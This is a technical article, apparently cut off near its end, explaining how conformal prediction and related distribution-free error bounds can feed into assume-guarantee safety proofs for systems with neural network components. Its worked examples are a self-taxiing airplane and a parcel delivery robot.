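# Conformal Prediction and Other Distribution-Free Error Bounds in System-Level AI Safety Arguments

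## What conformal bounds promise and what a system safety proof needs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error bound to the output of a predictive model. It uses the model's errors on a finite set of test cases with known answers to compute a margin that will contain the error on a new case with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution or the inner workings of the model, and its guarantee holds at any sample size, whereas much of classical statistics offers guarantees only in the limit of infinite data. Statisticians call such guarantees distribution-free. They matter to engineers who have to argue that a whole system is safe when one of its parts is a neural network, as in a self-driving car, a drone, or a software agent built on a language model.

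Much of such a system is ordinary code, such as a controller that turns a position estimate into a steering command or a software wrapper that blocks certain actions. This code can often be formally verified, which means that an engineer writes down a property and a tool or a person proves mathematically that the code has it in every permitted situation. The neural network that reads the camera image or the text usually can't be verified this way, so the engineer needs a numerical bound on its errors to fill the gap in the system's proof.

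### Why the network escapes proof

Verifying a neural network means deciding whether some property of its output holds for every input in a specified set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, review why this is hard. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, the problem is NP-complete, and verifiers that always reach an answer can need time exponential in the size of the network. Faster verifiers compute a guaranteed range for the output but sometimes have to report "unknown". Researchers mostly study a modest property called local robustness, which means that the network keeps the same label for all inputs within a small distance of one chosen input, such as a single picture.

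There are too many possible images to check one by one. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, count 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images at 1000 by 600 pixels. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), the number of inputs to a language model grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only query the model must try them all in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

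Verifiers have proved narrow properties of large networks, so size alone does not rule out verification. *Veriphi* (2026) tested a network of 105.8 million parameters that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. It proved the network robust to 5% changes in the problem data on 4 of 10 sampled problems, at an average of 2.6 seconds each. A deeper obstacle is that nobody can write down the property that matters most. For example, no formula over pixel values defines "this picture shows a red light", and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network.

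Engineers can respond by shrinking what they have to prove or by accepting a statistical guarantee. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) takes the first approach, separating a small module that a verifier can handle from the large pretrained model behind it. Both approaches appear in the annual contest for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), by the contest's organisers, still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. One entrant, Vanderbilt University's tool NNV, had added a conformal method to its exact ones. The conformal method copes better with larger networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

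### Split conformal prediction, step by step

An airplane that steers itself along a taxiway might use a neural network to estimate, from each picture taken by a forward-facing camera, how far the airplane is from the centre line. The engineers want a margin around that estimate.

They would normally use split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the data into one part for training and another for computing the bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the procedure, which in the taxiway case runs as follows.

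1. Train the network and then freeze it. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly an output fits the true answer. Here it is the absolute difference, in metres, between the estimated and the true distance.
2. Take n labelled pictures that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of each one.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miscoverage level α, the allowed probability that the bound fails. Take the score at position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.

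For any new picture, the engineers then report the network's estimate plus or minus q metres. They claim that the true distance lies in this interval with probability at least 1−α. The procedure assumes nothing about the network's quality. A poor network produces large scores and therefore a large q, so the interval is wide but the probability is still valid.

The network has to be frozen in the first step because networks tend to fit their training pictures better than new ones. Scores from training pictures would therefore be too small, and so would q.

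The proof is a counting argument. The new picture's score and the n calibration scores make n+1 scores in total, and we assume for now that no two are equal. If the n+1 pictures were equally likely to come in any order, the new picture's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore exactly k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α.

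The engineers computed q without the new score, so we still need to relate the new score's rank to q. If the new score is at most q, then at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank among all n+1 scores is at most k. If it is larger than q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k+1. The new score is therefore at most q exactly when it ranks among the k smallest, and the probability of this is k/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise the probability that the new score is at most q.

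The same counting also limits how cautious the bound can be. Rounding (n+1)(1−α) up adds less than one, so coverage stays below 1−α+1/(n+1) when scores have no ties, as with continuous measurements. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives both limits from this rank probability. The upper limit can fail when many scores are tied. For example, if every score is identical, coverage is 100% for any α.

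For α = 0.05 and n = 99 calibration pictures, (n+1)(1−α) is 95, so q is the 95th smallest score and the coverage without ties is 95/100, exactly the target. With n = 19, the product is 19, so q is the largest score and the coverage is again exactly 95%. With n = 18, the product is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. By convention q is then infinite, and the interval contains every possible distance, which makes it valid but useless. Setting q to the largest of the 18 scores would miss the target, because it would cover a new case with probability only 18/19, or 94.7%.

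The "+1" matters in small samples. An engineer with 20 scores might take the 19th smallest, reasoning that 19 out of 20 is 95%, but the coverage would be 19/21, about 90.5%. The correct choice is the 20th smallest, which gives coverage of 20/21, about 95.2%.

The choice of score does not affect validity, but it determines whether the interval is useful. If the score is the plain difference in metres, the interval is as wide in bright sun as in fog. Angelopoulos and his co-authors describe an alternative that divides the difference by an estimate of how noisy the case is, so the interval widens where the network is less reliable. They call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

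Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and co-authors published the earliest forms of conformal prediction in 1998 and 1999, and the same group of researchers introduced the split version in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

### Exchangeability

The proof assumed that the new picture had no special status among the n+1 pictures. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case stays the same under any reordering. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) states it more simply as the condition that, for any collection of values, all the orders in which they could have appeared are equally likely.

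Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition, which is somewhat weaker than independence. Suppose an engineer randomly draws 100 pictures, without replacement, from an airport's archive of 10,000 labelled taxiway pictures. She calibrates on the first 99 and treats the hundredth as the new case. The draws depend on one another because no picture can come up twice, but every order is equally likely, so the guarantee holds.

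Suppose instead that she calibrates on pictures from Monday to Friday and applies the bound on Saturday, while dirt builds up on the camera lens all week. Later pictures tend to have larger errors, so Saturday's score has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest of the 100. The order of the scores now carries information, and the guarantee no longer holds. She can't detect this from the procedure's output, because the calculation is the same and the resulting q looks just as plausible.

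The term "distribution-free" is thus easy to misread. The bound holds for any distribution, but the calibration data and the data seen in use must be drawn independently from the same one, or at least be exchangeable.

### What the 95% averages over

The rank argument proves marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new case. Suppose the engineer repeats the whole procedure many times. Each time, she draws 99 fresh pictures, computes q, draws one new picture and checks whether the error on it is within q. In the long run, the error is within q in at least 95% of these repetitions.

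In practice she calibrates once and then uses the resulting q for months. Shafer and Vovk explain that the 95% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. At that point it would be safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 on success, but after seeing the data, one might want to withdraw the offer. In one of their examples, a valid 95% method for a classifier with two possible labels can sometimes return an empty set, and anyone who sees that set knows it is wrong.

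The guarantee averages over calibration sets and over test inputs, and either average can hide failures. An unlucky calibration set may give a q that is too small for nearly all later cases. Calibration-conditional guarantees limit this risk by holding with high probability over the calibration draw. Failures may also be concentrated in one kind of input, which is the problem conditional coverage addresses.

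### Proving the system around the network

The safety argument also needs a proof about the rest of the system. Engineers generally can't prove everything at once, so they use compositional verification, in which they break the system into components, prove something about each, and combine the results. These results are component contracts, which state what a component may assume about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

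The basic logical step is the assume-guarantee rule, which lets engineers prove a system safe without analysing it as a whole. They prove that the system is safe if its difficult component meets its contract, and separately establish that the component does meet it. In symbols, let M₁ be the part that engineers can verify, M₂ the difficult part, P the safety property and A the assumption about M₂. If M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P.

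Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu illustrate the rule with a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the speed reaches zero within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red". The contract for the network is, in effect, that a picture of a red light produces the output "red". The first contract involves neither pixels nor neurons, and a standard model checker (a program that explores every state a design can reach) can check it.

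Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) present a real case study of this kind in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They analysed an experimental self-taxiing airplane system whose 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the airplane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The airplane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. They first checked the controller and the airplane's dynamics with perfect perception and found no errors. They then allowed the network to output anything and computed the weakest assumption that keeps the airplane safe, which rules out no more network behaviour than safety requires. In their coarsest model, the controller and dynamics had 99 states, while an assumption stated purely in terms of the network's outputs needed only 7.

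For the second half of the rule, they judged it infeasible to prove formally that the network and camera satisfy the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely. They proposed instead to monitor the network's outputs during operation and to use the assumption as a specification for testing and training.

The same logic applies to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends assume-guarantee reasoning for physical systems that contain them, but warns that contracts help only if the interfaces between components preserve the meaning of the data they pass. For example, a contract about distance in metres is of little use if the next component reads the number as feet.

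### For every input, or on average

It is tempting to drop the conformal bound straight into the second half of the rule. The controller proof assumes that the distance estimate is accurate to within some margin, and conformal prediction supplies a margin. But the two statements have different logical forms:

- The contract: for every permitted input, the error is at most e.
- The conformal bound: with probability at least 1−α over the calibration set and the new input, the error is at most q.

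A classical contract holds for every input that meets its stated conditions, including rare inputs and those chosen by an adversary. The conformal bound allows exceptions up to a total probability of α and does not limit which inputs they fall on. Suppose that 4% of taxiway pictures show wet ground at dusk and that the network's error exceeds q on every one of them. If it exceeds q on only 1% of the others, the overall miss rate is 4.96%. The claim of 95% coverage is then true, but it gives no protection to an airplane taxiing on wet ground at dusk.

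The controller's designer sets the margin e by working out how much error the system can tolerate, whereas the margin q is calculated from data. If the controller can tolerate an error of one metre and q is three metres, the bound is valid but the safety argument fails.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, build this difference into a tool for combining evidence about a system. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. One contract requires the perception component to report the distance to the car ahead within a given error, and another requires the controller to brake fully when that distance is too short. They used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify the part of the control system that overrides the throttle. Once the checker accepts a proof, the tool assigns the contract a probability of 1 regardless of the distribution of driving situations,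 because the proof covers every possible run. For evidence from testing, the tool samples simulated runs from a stated distribution, counts the successes and returns a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a stated level of confidence. That limit applies only to the stated distribution, so a different mix of weather and traffic would require a new one.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the same trade-off for autonomous systems in general. Exhaustive verification checks all possible behaviours, while statistical verification checks all but a small fraction of them but can handle systems that exhaustive methods cannot. They consider this trade-off practical, and for a network that processes images, statistical verification is often the only option.

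How useful the bound is depends on what the small fraction refers to. Suppose the controller is proved safe for any error up to q, whatever q turns out to be. The assume-guarantee rule still works, but it now concludes only that the airplane's response to one new picture is safe with probability at least 95%. If a camera delivers ten pictures a second and the bound fails on 5% of them, it fails once every two seconds on average. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error frequencies from 11,108 images and used them to calculate how often the network would violate its assumption. As the taxi run grew longer, the probability of at least one violation tended towards 1 for both versions of the network, including the more accurate one. A violation does not necessarily put the airplane off the taxiway, because an assumption stated only in terms of the network's outputs is stricter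 than safety requires.

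## Stating the error claim each component must meet

A component's error bound helps a safety argument only if it covers the event that the proof about the rest of the system relies on. Engineers therefore work backwards from that proof to find how large an error the system can tolerate, and when, and then state this as a claim they can test on labelled cases.

### A delivery robot

As an example, a robot carries parcels along a 60-metre path between two buildings. At 3 metres per second, a trip lasts about 20 seconds. The robot's camera takes ten frames per second, or 200 per trip. Two neural networks process each frame. An obstacle detector marks objects in the robot's path, and a range estimator estimates the distance to each marked object. A brake controller, written in ordinary code, applies the brakes when the nearest measured distance falls to a threshold and holds them until the robot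 stops. The engineers have verified this controller. The safety property is that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.

A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The robot travels at 3 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 3 metres. With perfect range estimates, it could start braking at a measured 3 metres. If the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.4 metres, a reading of 3.4 metres may mean a true distance of 3.0, so the controller has to brake at a measured 3.4 metres. If that reading is instead 0.4 metres too low, the true distance is 3.8 metres and the robot stops 0.8 metres short, which is safe but loses a little time.

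These figures assume continuous measurement and instant brakes. The robot travels 0.3 metres between frames, so a full proof would add that distance and an allowance for brake delay to the threshold. The emergency brake that Vin and colleagues analysed uses the same rule, with a threshold equal to a safety buffer plus the error bound.

Engineers can write the proof before they know the error bound. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion to prove that a broad class of controllers avoids collisions. The proofs allow for bounded errors in measured position and speed, and in how the motors and brakes respond. The bounds are symbols, so the results hold for any values, and an engineer can insert a number such as 0.4 metres later.

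In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write the network's output as the true quantity plus an error term. The proof about the system's motion then needs only a bound on that term, not a model of the camera.

For the robot, this gives two component contracts:

- **Detector:** it reports every obstacle in the robot's path in every frame in which the obstacle is within 4 metres.
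- **Range estimator:** its error is at most 0.4 metres in each of those frames.

Both contracts assume that obstacles stand still and are visible from at least 4 metres away. Braking must begin no later than 3 metres from the obstacle, which leaves a margin of at least 1 metre.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a more general form, the perception contract, which assigns a set of permitted outputs to each true state of the system. The set must contain the network's actual outputs in a stated range of environments, and the controller must keep the system in a safe region whichever permitted output it receives. For the range estimator, the permitted outputs at a true distance d are the values from d − 0.4 to d + 0.4. Earlier researchers built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in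 its lane.

### From an error bound to a safe trip

A short lemma connects the statistics to the proof. Let η be the error margin, and let G be the event that the error stays within η at every step of a trip.

1. The system proof establishes that whenever G occurs, the system is safe throughout the trip.
2. The calibration data establish that G has probability at least 1−α.

It follows that a trip is safe with probability at least 1−α. By the first premise, every trip on which G occurs is safe, so safety is at least as probable as G. The true probability of safety may be much higher, because many trips on which the error exceeds η are still safe. For example, the robot may overestimate a distance when nothing is close.

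Lindemann and colleagues give an example in which a robot must come within 0.6 units of two places with 95% probability, but knows their positions only from noisy sensors. The nonconformity score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and conformal prediction gives a bound C on it. The planner must then pass within 0.6 − C of each measured position, which is impossible if C is above 0.6. The distance to a true position is at most the distance to the measured one plus the sensor error, so when the bound holds, the robot passes within (0.6 − C) + C = 0.6 units of each place. In 500 simulated repetitions with 1,000 calibration samples each, C bounded the sensor errors 95.7% of the time.

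Both premises must use the same margin. If the controller is proved safe for any margin η, the engineers can calibrate first and set η to the conformal bound q. If the design fixes the margin in advance, say at 0.4 metres because a robot that braked any earlier could not get through a narrow gate, the engineers accept the range estimator only if q is at most 0.4 metres. A poor estimator can pass this test with a lucky calibration set, so a calibration-conditional guarantee is safer here.

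The second premise must also refer to the trips the robot will make with the final controller switched on. A robot that brakes earlier sees obstacles from different distances, which can change its errors.

### Scoring whole trips

Suppose the engineers calibrate the range estimator on single frames and obtain a bound that fails with probability 0.001 per frame. The lemma, however, requires the bound to hold in all 200 frames of a trip. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most 200 × 0.001, or 0.2, so the engineers can guarantee only that 80% of trips are safe.

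The share of trips with at least one failure depends on how the failures cluster. If failures were independent, about 18% of trips would contain at least one. If every affected trip failed in all its frames, only 0.1% of trips would be affected. The per-frame rate is the same in both cases, so the engineers cannot use it to determine which one applies.

Assuming that errors are independent is risky. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, analysed a self-driving car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and detects it with a laser scanner at ten frames per second. The tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash requires a further five frames without braking, so the detector must miss the car at least 14 times. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of test frames. They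 treated the misses as independent, allowed for sampling error and crowded scenes, and calculated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that an approach contains 14 or more misses.

They point out that the assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognises, the true probability would be at least ten times their figure. Engineers could avoid the assumption by treating each approach as one case and counting its missed frames.

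The robot's engineers could also keep per-frame bounds but make them far stricter. To hold the failure probability for a whole trip to 10⁻³, they would need to hold it to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. Geng and colleagues warn that bounds obtained this way become too wide to be practical as runs get longer. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers the same union bound over steps and adopts a bound on the whole time series as a more efficient alternative.

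The simplest bound of that kind gives each trip a single score, its largest error:

S = max(e₁, e₂, …, e₂₀₀)

where e₁ to e₂₀₀ are the errors in the 200 frames. The engineers then apply split conformal prediction to the trip scores exactly as they would to single errors. With 9,999 calibration trips and α = 3 × 10⁻⁴, for instance, q is the 9,997th smallest score. The largest error of a new trip is at most q with probability at least 1−α. If the largest error is at most q, so are all the others, and this is the event G in the lemma. It doesn't matter how the errors within a trip depend on one another.

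This makes the trip the unit of sampling. Neighbouring frames show the same obstacle in the same light, so frames from one trip are not independent draws. Whole trips can be independent if the engineers choose them at random from the trips the robot will make. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) likewise relies on simulated runs that are independent, and therefore exchangeable, even though the states within each run are not. The drawback is that 200 labelled frames from one trip yield only one score.

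*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared worst-case scores with averages in an experiment with a walking robot. The researchers calibrated a network that draws boxes around obstacles in a room. Their score for a room is the smallest enlargement of the boxes that encloses every real obstacle from every viewpoint, though in practice they checked a fixed sample of viewpoints. They proved that the enlarged boxes, combined with any planner that is safe when its map is correct, keep the collision rate below the chosen level. For comparison, they calibrated a second version on the error averaged over rooms and viewpoints. In 100 new simulated rooms, the second version missed obstacles more often than permitted at every level they tried, while the worst-case version stayed within its limit.

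With a maximum, the worst moment of the trip sets the margin for all the others. A range estimator may be several metres off for an object 30 metres away, and that error would set the margin instead of the errors that matter. Geng and colleagues describe methods that weight the errors differently at each time step, and propose separate bounds for different regions of the system's state. The delivery robot's contract concerns only obstacles within 4 metres, so its engineers can use an easier solution and leave all other frames out of the score.

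### Choosing the loss

The loss is the quantity that defines a failure, such as a missed obstacle, a distance error or a wrong action. It must be chosen so that the condition in the system proof holds whenever the loss stays within its bound.

A plausible loss can fail this test. Suppose the engineers certify that the average range error over a trip is below 0.1 metres. On one trip of 200 frames, the estimator overstates the range by 2 metres in five consecutive frames and is exact in the rest. The average error is 5 × 2/200, or 0.05 metres, which is within the certified limit. But if those five frames begin when an obstacle is 3.4 metres away, the robot starts braking only at 1.9 metres and hits the obstacle at about 1.8 metres per second, even though the certified claim is true.

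The absolute error has the opposite fault of being stricter than safety requires, because only overestimates delay braking. If the estimator often underestimates distances, an absolute-error bound will be wide and the controller will brake earlier than necessary. The engineers therefore use the largest overestimate within 4 metres as the trip's score, and give a trip without obstacles a score of zero. Underestimates still matter for usefulness, since unnecessary stops interfere with the robot's deliveries, but they belong in a separate performance requirement.

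The detector's score must give engineers a threshold to adjust, so recording only "missed" or "not missed" isn't enough. Detectors usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each object they report. Engineers can score each trip as 1 minus the lowest confidence the detector gave to any real obstacle in the path within 4 metres, with a confidence of 0 for any obstacle it didn't report. If the conformal bound is q, the controller must treat everything with a confidence of at least 1−q as an obstacle. A weak detector leads to a low threshold and many false alarms.

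A loss based on the controller's action matches the proof most closely. This loss can differ greatly from a distance error, as the taxiing airplane shows. In the coarsest model that Păsăreanu and colleagues built, suppose the airplane is 7 metres to the right of the centre line and points 20 degrees to the right. If the network reports 0 metres and 20 degrees, its position is wrong by 7 metres, but the controller still correctly turns left. Suppose instead that the airplane is 2.6 metres to the right and points 11.8 degrees to the left, and the network reports 2.8 metres and 11.6 degrees. Both errors are only 0.2, but they move the estimate across the boundaries at which the controller changes its command. The airplane then turns further left and violates the model's heading limit.

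The coarse model exaggerates the second case, but any controller that switches between commands has such boundaries. The disadvantage of an action-based loss is that it ties the evidence to one controller. If the engineers later change the steering rule, they must recompute every score. A bound on the distance error, by contrast, can support a proof about the new rule, provided the robot still meets the same kinds of situations.

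### Dividing the permitted failures

Suppose the operator allows at most one unsafe trip in 1,000. The engineers divide this limit into error budgets, one for each group of failures that could invalidate the proof.

| Part of the system | What must hold throughout a trip | Error budget |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector | Reports every obstacle in the path within 4 m | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Range estimator | Overestimates no distance within 4 m by more than 0.4 m | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
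| The rest | Brakes deliver 1.5 m/s², speed stays at or below 3 m/s, computer responds in time | 10⁻⁴ |

If all three conditions hold, the proof guarantees a safe trip. A trip can therefore be unsafe only if at least one condition fails, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most the sum of the budgets, 10⁻³. The verified controller code needs no share of this total. The union bound does not require the failures to be independent. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) adds the failure probabilities of two conformal bounds in this way, even though the second bound depends on the value of the first. A joint score for both networks can sometimes give a tighter bound than adding separate failure probabilities.

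The split is a design decision. A smaller budget for the range estimator requires a larger q, which causes earlier braking, while a smaller budget for the detector requires a lower confidence threshold, which causes more false alarms. The detector gets the largest share here because its errors are the hardest to reduce. The engineers should fix the shares before they see the calibration scores, since choosing the split that looks best on those scores would invalidate the guarantee.

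Conventional parts can use up a substantial share of the error allowed for the whole system. In the emergency-brake study, Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as required in at least 99% of cases. Their bound for the whole system was 94.59%, so this assumption accounts for one of the 5.41 percentage points of failure that the bound allows. The delivery robot's brakes, speed control and computer must together fail on no more than one trip in 10,000, and the engineers need separate evidence that they meet this limit.

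Engineers can also run the calculation in the other direction, measuring each component and adding up the results to see what the system achieves. Delahaye and Caillaud's *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) presents an early theory of probabilistic contracts that supports both directions.

Whether the detector meets a per-trip budget depends on how often the robot encounters an obstacle. If this happens on one trip in ten, the detector can fail on 6 in 1,000 of those trips and still meet its budget of 6 × 10⁻⁴. If the operator moves the robot to a busier site where every trip involves an obstacle, the same failure rate puts the detector at ten times its budget. Salay and colleagues set separate bounds on how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the detector fails in it.

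### Hazards outside the budget

The budgets cover only failures of the conditions in the table. Suppose a person steps out of a doorway 2 metres in front of the robot. The detector reports the person at once, the distance is exact and the brakes work perfectly, but the robot needs 3 metres to stop and hits the person at about 1.7 metres per second. Every component has met its contract, but the proof assumed stationary obstacles that are visible from 4 metres, and this person was moving and came into view at 2 metres.

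A stronger proof can remove some of these gaps. For moving obstacles with a known maximum speed, Mitsch and colleagues proved "passive safety", meaning that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. The robot could still stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it, so they also proved a stricter property under which the robot leaves others enough room to brake. This requires further assumptions about how quickly the others react and how hard they can brake.

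A contract can also include assumptions about the component's surroundings. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a component a separate contract for each situation it may face and combines them into an overall guarantee, weighting each by how probable its situation is. It tests this on individual components and leaves linking several components' contracts to future work. Someone still has to think of each situation in advance. The labels also depend on what people notice. If the people who label the calibration trips overlook a glass door, the scores will omit the detector's failure to detect it.

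Salay and colleagues reserve part of what they call the risk budget for hazards that the analysis has not covered. They mention that the size of this part could be based on a United States catalogue of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They note that this would require data on human drivers to apply to automated ones. The delivery robot's engineers have already allotted the whole 10⁻³ to failures they can name. They must either cut those shares to reserve some for unknown hazards or state that their figure covers only unsafe trips from the listed causes.

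## Choosing a form of guarantee and counting the data

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the delivery robot is judging one system, which its engineers calibrated once. In the earlier example, they had 9,999 calibration trips and took the 9,997th smallest score as q, their bound on the range estimator's largest overestimate in a trip. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability that a new trip's score exceeds q is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. But about 42% of calibration sets produce a q for which this probability is above 3 × 10⁻⁴.

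### How far coverage strays from its target

The 42% comes from the distribution of realised coverage, the share of all future cases that score at or below q once q is fixed. Suppose no two scores are equal, and each calibration score is replaced by the share of all possible cases that score lower. If the draws are independent, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. Since q is the kth smallest of n scores, its realised coverage has the same distribution as the kth smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which is Beta(k, n+1−k). The mean of this distribution is k/(n+1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument. If some scores are tied, realised coverage is at least as good as the Beta distribution implies, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show.

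For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901 and coverage has a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. About 96% of calibration sets therefore give coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes.

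Coverage varies more from one predictor to another when calibration sets are smaller. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, with 100 calibration points and a 90% target, about 46% of predictors have coverage below 90% and about 10% have coverage below 86%.

The advice to use 1,000 cases doesn't apply to strict targets. Even with 10,000 cases, the robot's miss rate varies across calibration sets, with a mean of 3 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1.7 in 10,000. About 6% of calibration sets give a miss rate more than twice the budget. So few scores are above q that one or two unusual trips can change q substantially.

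Marginal coverage makes sense for someone who approves many separately calibrated systems, because those with coverage above the target offset those below it. The operator of one fleet can't rely on that average. A reviewer can at least ask to see how much coverage varies between calibration sets. For example, *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties*, a 2024 study of object detectors, plots the exact coverage distribution for each of its three image datasets and marks the 1% and 99% points.

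### Bounds that hold for most calibration sets

A calibration-conditional guarantee means that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration draw, the miss rate is at most α. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that split conformal prediction gives such guarantees if engineers set q to a somewhat higher score.

Let t be the score that exactly a fraction α of all cases exceed. If the miss rate of q is above α, then q lies below t. At least k calibration scores are then below t, so at most n−k exceed it. The number of scores above t follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The engineers therefore choose the smallest k for which

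P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n−k) ≤ δ.

For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. For the range estimator, it gives the largest of the 9,999 scores, because the probability that no calibration trip exceeds t is 0.9997⁹⁹⁹⁹, or 4.98%.

Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Engineers run ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter level α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 cases this means using the 940th score, which is only a little more cautious. The formula is impractical for small α because the level must stay above zero, so the range estimator would need more than ln(1/δ)/(2α²), or 16.6 million, trips. A third formula from Vovk works better at small α but would still require about 20,000 trips. A computer can do the exact binomial calculation in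 a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use either formula.

Sánchez-Domínguez et al. point out that the calculation also works in reverse, so a reviewer can find the miss rate that an existing marginal bound guarantees at a given confidence level. If the robot's engineers submit the 9,997th score, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the budget.

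Vovk's result requires independent draws, not just exchangeability, and is specific to split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that no comparable finite-sample result was then known for other distribution-free methods, such as those that reuse the training data for calibration.

### Testing a fixed margin

If a narrow gate fixes the margin at 0.4 metres, the engineers don't need to compute q. They can run n trips and count the number x on which the estimator overstates a distance by more than 0.4 metres. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the failure rate p at which so few failures would be just improbable enough:

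P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ x) = δ.

At 95% confidence, p is about 3.0/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. This method and the conformal bound use the same binomial calculation. This method suits a component that engineers must accept or reject as it is. If the design can adapt to the value of q, the conformal bound is more suitable.

The engineers must fix n in advance. Suppose they plan 9,985 trips, see one failure, and continue to 15,800 trips, where one failure would be acceptable. A bad component then has two chances to pass, so their confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

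### Losses that come in degrees

Some requirements concern an average amount of harm. For instance, when a detector draws a box around an obstacle, the loss could be the share of the obstacle left outside the box. Padding the box by λ centimetres reduces this loss but blocks more of the path.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for choosing the padding λ. Engineers compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss for each candidate padding. They then choose the smallest padding such that the bound is below α at that padding and at every larger one. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration draw, the expected loss at the chosen padding is at most α.

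The engineers can try many paddings on the same data without weakening the guarantee, because more padding never increases the loss. Let the critical padding be the one at which the true expected loss equals α. The engineers can choose a smaller padding only if the confidence bound at the critical padding is below the true expected loss there, which happens with probability at most δ.

The amount of data needed depends on the confidence bound. With r for the average loss on the calibration set and all losses between 0 and 1, engineers can choose among these:

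- **Hoeffding:** r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It is simple but ignores how much the losses vary.
- **Empirical Bernstein:** r + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)), where s is the standard deviation of the calibration losses. It is much tighter than Hoeffding when the losses vary little and n is large.
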